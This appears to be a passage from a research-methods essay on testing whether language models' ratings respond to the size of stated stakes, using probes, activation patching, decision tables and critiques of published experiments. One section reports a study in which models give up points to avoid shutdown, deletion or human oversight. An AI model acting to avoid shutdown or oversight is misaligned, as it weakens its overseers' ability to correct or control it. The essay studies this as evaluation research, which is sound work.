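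A failed spoken comprehension test shows only that the model did not use the magnitude to answer that question. The magnitude may still be present in the model. The scope test is still hard to interpret, because a model that can't use a number when asked about it directly may not use it in a rating either. The tester should rewrite the numeral if the magnitude is missing, but changing the question or adding examples is more likely to help if it is present.

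### Swapping one number for another

Researchers test whether a model uses a number that a probe has found by changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, copied internal states between runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it completed number comparisons such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". In one example, they copied states from the run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, and the model answered 3. It now treated the first number as the larger one, but it reported the number in its own prompt rather than 60. A swap can therefore change how large the model treats a number as being without changing the numeral it reports.

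Most of the swap's effect came from a single direction in the hidden state, which has 3,584 entries. A tester can swap the component along such a direction and leave everything else alone. If s and l are the hidden states for the small and the large number, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

new state = s + (v·l − v·s) × v

where v·l and v·s are the positions of the two states along v. Hindupur and colleagues also traced the next steps. One component copied the first number's size to the position of the second, and 12 neurons in the following layers contributed to the comparison.

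This is strong evidence about a narrow task. The main experiments used two-digit numbers that began with different digits, and they asked for a comparison, which rating questions don't do. The researchers claim only that changing this direction is enough to change the answer, not that the model depends on it. The model may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

A swap that changes a number's size can also change its length in digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports an experiment that pushed Llama-3-8B's hidden states along a direction associated with the number of digits. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence in its answers about 70 times as much as pushes in random directions did. The change at layer 27 was about a sixtieth as large as at layer 5. A tester can separate size from length with swaps between 100, 900 and 1,000, as in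 the earlier check on ratings.

### A procedure for a scope test

The steps below apply probes and swaps to the example of a model that rates, from 1 to 7, how much it dislikes copying an address.

1. Write the prompt with several hundred quantities and a dozen wordings. Save the hidden states at every layer, both at the last token of the numeral and at the answer position, which is the last token before the rating.
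2. At each of these two positions, train a probe to predict ln(N). Test it on quantities and wordings that it has not seen, and check that it does better than a prediction based on the number of digits alone.
3. In the known-value task, replace the state for 10 copies with the state for 10,000. Find the layers at which this raises the model's rating of the cost.
4. Make the same replacement in the scope test and measure how much the rating of dislike changes.

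The whole-number rating is too coarse for the last step. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the tester can use these to calculate an average:

average rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

Suppose the average is 5.05 for 10 copies, 5.20 for 10,000, and 5.17 when the tester runs the prompt with 10 but swaps in the model's internal state from the prompt with 10,000. The model would probably answer 5 in all three cases, but the swap has produced 80 per cent of the difference between the two prompts' averages, since (5.17 − 5.05) ÷ (5.20 − 5.05) = 0.8.

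If the average ratings for 10 and 10,000 copies are identical, a complete swap is pointless. Replacing everything at the numeral from the first layer onwards turns the computation for 10 copies into the computation for 10,000, which the tester already knows will give the same average rating. A better experiment is to strengthen the magnitude at the answer position by pushing the hidden state along the direction that raised the cost rating in the known-value task. If the rating of dislike also rises, the later layers can turn a magnitude into a rating, and the number was probably not reaching them in a usable form.

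That push might simply make the model write a higher digit, so the tester should repeat it with a reversed scale, on which 1 means the strongest dislike. Greater dislike should then lower the rating. If the push raises the rating on both scales, it is acting on the digits in the answer rather than on dislike.

The table covers every combination of results from the two probes and the swap. It applies only if the swap worked in the known-value task and the whole-number ratings were flat.

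| Probe finds magnitude at the numeral | Probe finds magnitude at the answer position | Swap changes the average rating | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The number affects the answer, but rounding hides it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The number arrives but has no effect on the rating |
| Yes | No | No | The model forms the magnitude but does not carry it to the answer |
| No | No | No | The model misreads the number, or both probes missed it |
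| No | Yes | Either | The model puts the number together at a later token, such as "copies" |
| Either | No | Yes | The number affects the answer in a form that the second probe missed |

The second and third rows show where the number is lost, but not why. A model that is indifferent to the number of copies might never carry that number to the answer position, because its answer doesn't depend on it. A model that would value the larger stakes more but fails to use the number would produce the same result. The known-value task helps a little in distinguishing the two. If the magnitude reaches the answer position when the question is about cost, the model can carry it there, and the loss is due to something about the question on dislike.

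### How close published studies have come

No published study appears to have applied this procedure to a scope test. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) comes closest. It examined Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, which had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also cause it "pain", with an intensity from 1 to 10.

The model almost always avoided option 3, whatever the stated intensity of pain. This response was flat, but avoidance was already so high at mild pain that it could hardly rise. Linear probes at the last token explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in stated intensity, depending on which part of the network they used. But Bianco and Shiller tested the probes on the prompts they had trained them on, so these figures may be too high.

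The researchers then pushed the hidden state at layer 15 along the direction that separated pleasure prompts from pain prompts. At the average baseline, the odds of choosing 2 over 3 were about 3.5 to 1. The strongest pushes raised them to about 9 to 1 or cut them to about 0.7 to 1, while small pushes had no measurable effect. When they replaced the whole state with the average state for pleasure or for pain, the odds did not change, possibly because they replaced only the last token's state. The model has 42 layers, and the later ones could still get the description of pain from earlier tokens. The researchers did not replace the state for mild pain with the state for severe pain, which they would have needed to do to test scope.

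*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the number of lives saved for each life sacrificed. Several models favoured saving more lives when the dilemma was in text, but their responses often barely changed with the number when the dilemma was in an image. The study also plotted the models' hidden states, grouped by the moral concern that dominated the answer. Probing those states for the number of lives could show whether the models failed to extract it from the image or extracted it but didn't use it.

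Other researchers have looked for value itself in the hidden states, which could help separate what a model values from how it answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted to models' choices, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) also tested whether changing the hidden states along a probe's direction affects choices. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe to predict how much it preferred each task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences. When they pushed the hidden states of two tasks in opposite directions along the probe's axis, the chance that the model chose a given task rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Pushing the hidden states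 along random directions had no effect.

A tester could use this probe to score the copying job at 10 and 10,000 copies. If the longer job scores much lower but the model rates both jobs 5, the difference is probably lost when the model answers. Equal probe scores are harder to interpret. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on different tasks rather than different amounts of one task, so it may not respond to quantity at all. The tester could check this by having the model play Mara, the character who minds every copy equally. The probe at least partly tracks the preferences of characters the model plays, so its scores should fall as Mara's job gets longer.

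Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed models' hidden states without changing any visible text. They had models write about two meaningless "zones", then ran the same text through the model again while pushing its hidden states in a positive or negative direction for one zone only. They stopped pushing before asking the model to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the choice shifted robustly in line with the push. A tester could similarly push the hidden states towards a larger magnitude while the model processes "10 copies", then stop and ask for the rating. The result would not necessarily reveal the model's own feelings, because Berg and Kaiser found an effect of about the same size when the text described another person's visit to the zone.

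### Misleading probes and failed swaps

A probe may succeed by detecting something other than the number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that probes can pick up features that merely correlate with the intended one, and that flexible probes can fit noise. In a scope test, one obvious correlated feature is the length of the numeral. To check for noise, the tester can shuffle the quantities among the prompts and retrain the probe, which should then fail on new prompts.

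A probe may find a copy of the number that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. Probes recovered the count from parts of the last layer where swapping activations between images no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swaps did change the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not prove that the number is absent.

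The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to intervene. Gilg and colleagues' probe generalised best at layer 32, but pushes had the most effect at layer 23. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a study of how a small Qwen model chooses between short-term and long-term options. Their probes worked best at layer 26 and their pushes at layers 19 to 22. Cacioli's study of number size also found stronger effects in earlier layers. A tester who tries a swap only where the probe is most accurate could easily get a null result from a model that uses the number.

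A null result is also uninformative if the intervention itself does not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to push hidden states towards a different answer. The intervention failed a check set in advance, so the study drew no conclusion either way. In a scope test, the known-value task can serve as the check. If swapping 10 for 10,000 doesn't change the rating of a cost that plainly depends on the number, the tester has no reason to expect it to change a rating of dislike. Even a swap that passes may miss part of the relevant information, which could be spread over several directions or encoded nonlinearly.

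An intervention may also work with one wording of a prompt and not with another. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and found a single neuron whose adjustment changed its answer from 17 to 15. With a new prompt, the same adjustment still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17, so a tester who recorded only the answer would have missed the effect. Setting the same neuron to zero did carry over, raising the share of 17s from 2 to 77 per cent in answers to new wordings of a question about the range 1 to 40. Testing several wordings and recording the probabilities guards against mistaking one prompt's result for a general one.

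Outsiders can't do any of this with closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, because the developers don't release the hidden states. The developers could run the procedure themselves or give outside testers access. Testing an open model instead would show where that model loses the number, but a closed model with different training and a different tokenizer might lose it somewhere else or not at all.

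## Reaching a verdict, and what published AI studies can support

A tester can have up to five kinds of evidence about a flat response: comprehension questions, a change of notation, a change of answer format, a known-value task and, for an open model, probes and swaps. Most testers will have only two or three of these, and the results may disagree, so it helps to decide before collecting answers which verdict each combination of results will lead to.

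The tester also needs to define "flat", and can reuse the quarter-point margin suggested for comparing notations. A response might count as flat if the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference between the lowest and highest stakes lies within that margin of zero, and as rising if the whole interval lies above the margin. With 200 answers at each level and a standard deviation of half a point, the interval extends about 0.1 on either side of the observed difference. A difference of up to 0.15 would then count as flat and one of more than 0.35 as rising. If the difference falls in between, the tester needs more answers.

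### A decision table

The table applies when the original scope test was flat. The notation and format columns give the result of repeating that test with only the notation or only the answer format changed. The known-value task keeps the original numerals and answer format.

| Comprehension | Clearer notation | Different answer format | Known-value task | Inside the model | What the flat response points to |
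|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Rises | Flat | Flat | No magnitude at the numeral | Reading |
| Pass | Flat | Rises | Flat | Magnitude reaches the answer position | Answering |
| Pass | Flat | Rises | Rises | Swap changes the known-value rating only | Valuing: the original question left the number unused |
| Pass | Flat | Flat | Rises | Swap changes the known-value rating only | Valuing: the model probably gives larger stakes no extra weight |
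| Pass | Rises | Flat | Rises | Any result | No conclusion without an emphasis-only control |
| Pass | Flat | Flat | Flat | Any result | No conclusion: the control itself may have failed |
| Fail | Flat | Flat | Flat | Any result | No conclusion: the model misreads the number and may have a second fault |
| Pass | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | No conclusion |

In the top three rows, the model responds more strongly to the stakes once the tester removes an obstacle, which can reveal a false negative. Before treating the stronger response as evidence of value, the tester should check that it disappears when the model plays a character who doesn't care about the number of copies.

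The two "valuing" verdicts depend on whether the result changes when the answer format does. Suppose a model's ratings of dislike are flat, although its known-value ratings rise, which shows that the scale can express a difference. But the model would sort files for 5 minutes to avoid 10 copies and for 300 minutes to avoid 10,000. The number apparently affected its choices but not its ratings, assuming that it wasn't just picking the quicker job. If its choices are flat as well, indifference becomes the most likely explanation.

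A rise under clearer notation is hard to interpret if the known-value ratings already rose with the original numerals, which shows that the model can read them. The new notation may have made the model more likely to use the number, or it may have hinted at the answer the tester wanted.

If the tester can run only one check, I would choose the known-value task, because it tests reading and answering together in the format of the scope test. If ratings in that task rise, neither reading nor answering is likely to explain all of the flatness in the scope test. If they stay flat, the scope test probably could not have detected a preference, and the tester can stop there. The task should include an assigned character as well as a stated price.

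Some combinations of results do not appear in the table. The safest rule is to count them as "no conclusion", so that nobody can choose an interpretation after seeing the data.

### How far a flat result should change an estimate

The value of a check depends on how likely the fault was beforehand. Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model values larger stakes more. If the model doesn't value them more, it gives a flat response with probability 0.95. If it does value them more, it gives a flat response with probability 0.9 when it misreads the number and 0.1 when it reads it correctly. These figures are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

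If m is the chance of misreading, then

chance that a model that values larger stakes more gives a flat response = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m)

With m = 0.3 this comes to 0.34, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model values larger stakes more:

(0.5 × 0.34) ÷ (0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.26

If checks have cut the chance of misreading to 0.05, the same flat result lowers the probability to about 0.13. Even with no chance of misreading, the probability would fall only to about 0.10, because a model that reads the number can still give a flat response for other reasons.

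A check can cut m from 0.3 to 0.05 only if it screens out most models that misread the number in the scope test. If 95 per cent of the models that read the number correctly pass the check, no more than about 12 per cent of those that misread it can pass. If half of the misreading models passed, m would fall only to about 0.18, and the final probability would be 0.21.

The assumed 0.1 is also probably too low for isolated ratings. Marks and Vollberg found that models gave rather flat ratings to sums of money that they handled well in gambles. The next table compares 0.1 with 0.6 as the probability that a model gives a flat response even though it reads the number and values larger stakes more.

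| Chance of misreading | Final probability if the format hides the preference 10% of the time | If it does so 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

With the less reliable format, comprehension checks barely change the conclusion. A better answer format would change it much more, lowering the probability from 0.39 to 0.13 in the middle row.

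### What published experiments varied

Researchers have varied the stakes for language models in several ways. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which the highest-scoring move came with a stated intensity of pain. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced the pain with outcomes specific to AI, such as deletion. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the penalties in a different game by factors of up to 1,000. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) asked models how much they would donate when between one and three million children were hungry.

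| Study | Stakes | Answer | Controls present | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeling and colleagues | Pain or pleasure, from 1 to 10 or in eight verbal grades | 1, 2 or 3 | A game with no pain or pleasure; two kinds of scale | Questions about which intensity is greater; larger prizes |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Six outcomes, each ranked from 0 to 10 | 1, 2 or 3 | Rank 0; several outcomes in one format | Amounts in ordinary units; a known-value version; another answer format |
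| Han and colleagues | Penalties multiplied by 0.01 to 1,000 | Cooperate or defect | A prediction of no change; five languages | Comprehension questions; the same penalties in another notation |
| Raiyan | 1 to 3,000,000 hungry children | $0 to $5, in whole dollars | Reworded prompts; comparisons that convey size | Comprehension questions; a known-value task; room for larger gifts |

### Ranks from 0 to 10

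Keeling and colleagues used the same kind of points game as Bianco and Shiller, in which choosing 3 earns the most points but brings "a momentary feeling of pain". They prompted each model to earn as many points as possible. Nine models, all now old, played 50 times at each intensity. When the game included no pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly chose option 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided that option when the pain was severe. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain at every intensity, so their responses didn't change as the pain increased.

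Misread numerals are a very unlikely cause, since the ranks only run from 1 to 10. If m were 0.01 in the probability example, ruling out misreading would lower the final probability from 0.102 to 0.095, which is hardly worth an extra experiment. A more plausible cause is that avoiding the pain meant giving up only one point, by choosing 2 instead of 3. If a model would give up a point to avoid even the mildest pain, the test can't show whether it is more averse to severe pain. Keeling and colleagues also suggest that safety training may make some models avoid any mention of pain, which would mask a graded response.

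A tester could separate these explanations by offering 10, 100 or 1,000 points for choosing 3 and finding where each model switches at each pain intensity. A model with a graded aversion should need more points to choose 3 when the pain is worse. One trained to avoid pain regardless of points should not choose 3 for any of these prizes. Because the prizes would include larger numbers, this version would need the comprehension questions that the original could do without.

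The results from the verbal scale were harder to interpret than those from the numerical one. The labels ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play more than three-quarters of the time at "extremely intense", but less than a tenth of the time at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues think that the models missed the intended order of the labels. If so, the models misread the scale even though it contained no numbers.

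Llama 3.1 405B responded to the numerical ranks of pain but always took the extra point on the verbal scale. This difference cannot show that the model misread the words, even though it resembles the effect of notation in the decision table, because the scales differ in more than notation. No verbal label corresponds to a particular rank, and the numerical prompt describes both ends of its scale, while the verbal prompt gives one label with nothing to compare it to.

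Mikaelson and colleagues used the same game to test eight models on five threats (reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight and deletion) and one reward, free time. They tested each model 50 times at each rank from 0 to 10. They classified 26 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome as showing no trade-off.

Because the digits and the answer format stay the same across outcomes, a model's response to one outcome can serve as a control for another. When the threat was deletion, and the ranks stood for probabilities in steps of 10 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched cleanly between ranks 4 and 5. It could therefore tell these ranks apart and was willing to give up the extra point. Its choices did not change at all with the amount of free time, and neither the digits nor the answer format explains this well.

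By my count from their results, 14 of the 26 combinations come from models that responded to the ranks of at least one other outcome. The other 12 come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed no trade-off anywhere. A response to another outcome is a weaker control for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.1 switched between ranks 0 and 1 of deletion, which shows that it could tell some risk from none, but not that it could tell a small risk from a large one.

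Claude Sonnet 4.5's indifference to free time thus points to the valuing stage, but the prompt tells the model to maximise points, and a model that would like more free time might still follow that instruction. A known-value version of the same game would replace the free time in option 2 with a number of bonus points equal to the rank. The two options would tie at rank 1, and a model that follows its instructions should choose option 2 from rank 2 upwards. If it does, the free-time result means either that the model places little value on free time or that the instruction outweighs it. The tester would have to remove the instruction to tell which.

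The study found coherent preferences in only five of the 48 combinations. The researchers classified another 17 as "weak" because the change in responses was too irregular to count as a gradual shift or a clean switch. In several of these, the model went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it. Irregular responses may be poor evidence of coherent preferences, but a scope test should count them because they still changed with rank, which brings the total to 22 of 48.

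The researchers put only one combination in their highest category, Gemini 2.5 Pro's smooth response to capability restrictions. As printed in the paper's appendix, that prompt defines rank 0 as no shutdown time and rank 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, but then says that the model will lose access to tools such as web search. Gemini may have been responding to a shutdown, a loss of tools or both. Asking the model what a rank of 8 meant would have revealed this mismatch.

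Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided the threats only to protect their chances of scoring in later rounds, by adding a sentence saying that this was the final round. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which they took as partial support for this explanation. But the slope only went from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected 10 answers per rank instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, a slope of that size would probably have lost significance anyway.

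For most of the threats, the ranks don't measure an amount. A shutdown of rank 8 doesn't have to last twice as long as one of rank 4. Deletion comes closest, because its ranks are probabilities. The free-time ranks do measure an amount, because the prompt makes them proportional to duration, although it doesn't specify the time per rank. That part of the game is therefore already a scope test, over a tenfold range. Stating the length of a shutdown as 1, 100 or 10,000 hours would create a scope test for a threat too, but it would also make numeracy a serious concern.

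### One child or three million

Raiyan used numbers large enough for misreading to matter. Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, could donate any whole number of dollars from a hypothetical $5. The mean donation was $3.29 for one hungry child and $2.38 for three million, an elasticity of about −0.02.

If the models read the numbers imprecisely, donations would vary less with the number of victims, but there is no obvious reason they would fall as that number rose. Something in the prompts evidently affected the answers, but it may not have been the number. The example prompt for one victim names a six-year-old called Amara, while the example for 100,000 describes children in general. The paper's main finding is that the models on average gave more to a named child than to a group described by statistics, so the name could account for part of the decline.

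Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give more as the number of victims rises. I doubt this holds here, because the number refers to the children who need help, not those the donation would help. Five dollars buys about as much food in a large famine as in a small one, so a donor who cares only about results could reasonably give the same amount to both. The waterfowl survey avoided this problem by varying how many deaths the covers would prevent.

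The $5 limit left little room for donations to rise in any case. If the mean donation had gone from $3.29 for one child to the full $5 for three million, the elasticity would have been only 0.03. Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model whose donations showed no trend, had given an average of $4.90 or more in both conditions of an earlier experiment, so the limit alone may explain the lack of a trend. Qwen3-235B also showed no trend but had given less in that experiment. Without a comprehension or known-value check, its result supports no conclusion.

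A second version of the prompts added comparisons, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. Donations rose at the two largest numbers, but the overall decline remained. The comparisons may have helped the models grasp the numbers, or they may have made the scene more vivid. Adding an equally vivid detail unrelated to size would be a better control than adding only emphasis, which would not fully separate these effects because it adds no image.

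Other experiments in the paper avoid large numerals. In one, the models read a full description of one sick child or of eight. The mean donations were $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight, and the reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval of about 10 cents on either side of the difference (if the repeated answers count as independent). In another, the models saw a named girl and a general fund for millions of people side by side, and gave an average of $2.47 to the girl and $1.28 to the fund. Failing to understand that eight or millions is more than one is an unlikely explanation for either result.

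It is less clear whose values these donations reflect. In all but the first experiment, the system prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study who should answer "as a person would". The models could also define the identifiable victim effect, the human tendency to give more to a named individual, about 95 per cent of the time, so they may have been imitating human donors. Repeating the experiments without the persona, and with donations that help a stated number of children, would better test the models' own values.

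### When the response should have been flat

Han and colleagues ran the reverse of a scope test, changing the numbers in a way that theory predicts will have no effect. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the original version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets a penalty of 10.

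Multiplying all the penalties by the same positive number does not change these incentives. The researchers used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and had five models play 10,000 ten-round games, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when the prompt called players cooperative than when it called them selfish.

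| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

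All five models changed their behavior by more than chance would explain. The largest changes came at the low end, where the penalties are decimals such as 0.02 and 0.06. Claude and Gemini reversed their response to the persona there, cooperating more when told they were selfish.

Misreading is one possible cause. Han and colleagues note that small decimals are rare in text and that tokenizers split them differently, but they also list explanations that don't involve reading. For example, the prompt describes the same criminal interrogation as the penalties shrink, and that story may have more influence when the penalties are tiny. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. Stating penalties of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 as 2, 6 and 10 tenths would be one way to do so. If cooperation moved back towards the rate for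 penalties of 2, 6 and 10, the decimals would be the more likely cause.

The game's wording caused a separate comprehension problem, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the players to maximise their reward. This wording was the same at every multiplier, so it cannot by itself explain why cooperation changed with scale within a language, but it does make comparisons between languages unreliable.

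The results also show why scope tests should report each model separately. Averaged over the five models, cooperation varied by 15.4 percentage points across the multipliers, less than it did for three of the models on their own. Some models became more cooperative as the penalties grew and others less, so their changes partly cancelled out. An average scope elasticity near zero could likewise result from averaging models whose responses rise with models whose responses fall.

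### The charge that numeracy can excuse any flat result

A sceptic could say that all these checks protect a favoured conclusion from the evidence. If a model gives a flat response, someone who believes it gives more weight to larger stakes can say it misread the number. If the model passes a comprehension test, they can say it understood the number but didn't use it. If it uses the number in a known-value task, they can say that a question about dislike is different.

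The objection is fair when people choose the excuse after seeing the result. If a tester tries six notations and accepts any that gives a significant rise at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The tester should therefore write down the stakes, notations, definition of "flat", pass rules and the verdict for each combination of results before collecting the answers. The plan can then specify when to reject misreading as an explanation. If misreading is the cause, the known-value ratings should also be flat when the numerals are the same, so the tester has to drop that explanation if those ratings rise.

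Evidence that a model misreads the number can weaken the evidence against it valuing larger stakes, but adds none in favour. In the probability example, if the model certainly misreads the number, nearly all of the evidence against is cancelled, and a flat result lowers the probability that it values larger stakes only from 0.5 to 0.49.

Positive results need to meet the same standard. Under the original assumptions and a 0.3 chance of misreading, a model that values larger stakes more has a 0.66 probability of giving a rising response, compared with 0.05 for a model that doesn't. A rising response would then increase the probability that a model values larger stakes more from 0.5 to 0.93. But a model may also rate bigger numbers higher out of habit, or because it has guessed the purpose of the test. If such causes produced a rise in 40 per cent of the models that don't value larger stakes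 more, the probability would reach only 0.62. The game experiments give some reason to worry about this, since the scale of the numbers affected behavior even when the incentives didn't change.

A tester should therefore consider a fault in the test as readily after a rise as after a flat result. The plan should include the indifferent character, the irrelevant order number and the reversed scale whatever the first result is. A tester who looks for faults only after a flat result will tend to overestimate the model's sensitivity to stakes.

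Even after every check, it can still be argued that the model might value larger stakes more but never use the number when asked about its own dislike. If the known-value ratings rise while the model's own ratings and choices stay flat in every format in the plan, the results would be the same under this explanation as under indifference. Anyone who still wants to defend this explanation should name a new question on which the two would differ, and say in advance which answer would count against this explanation.
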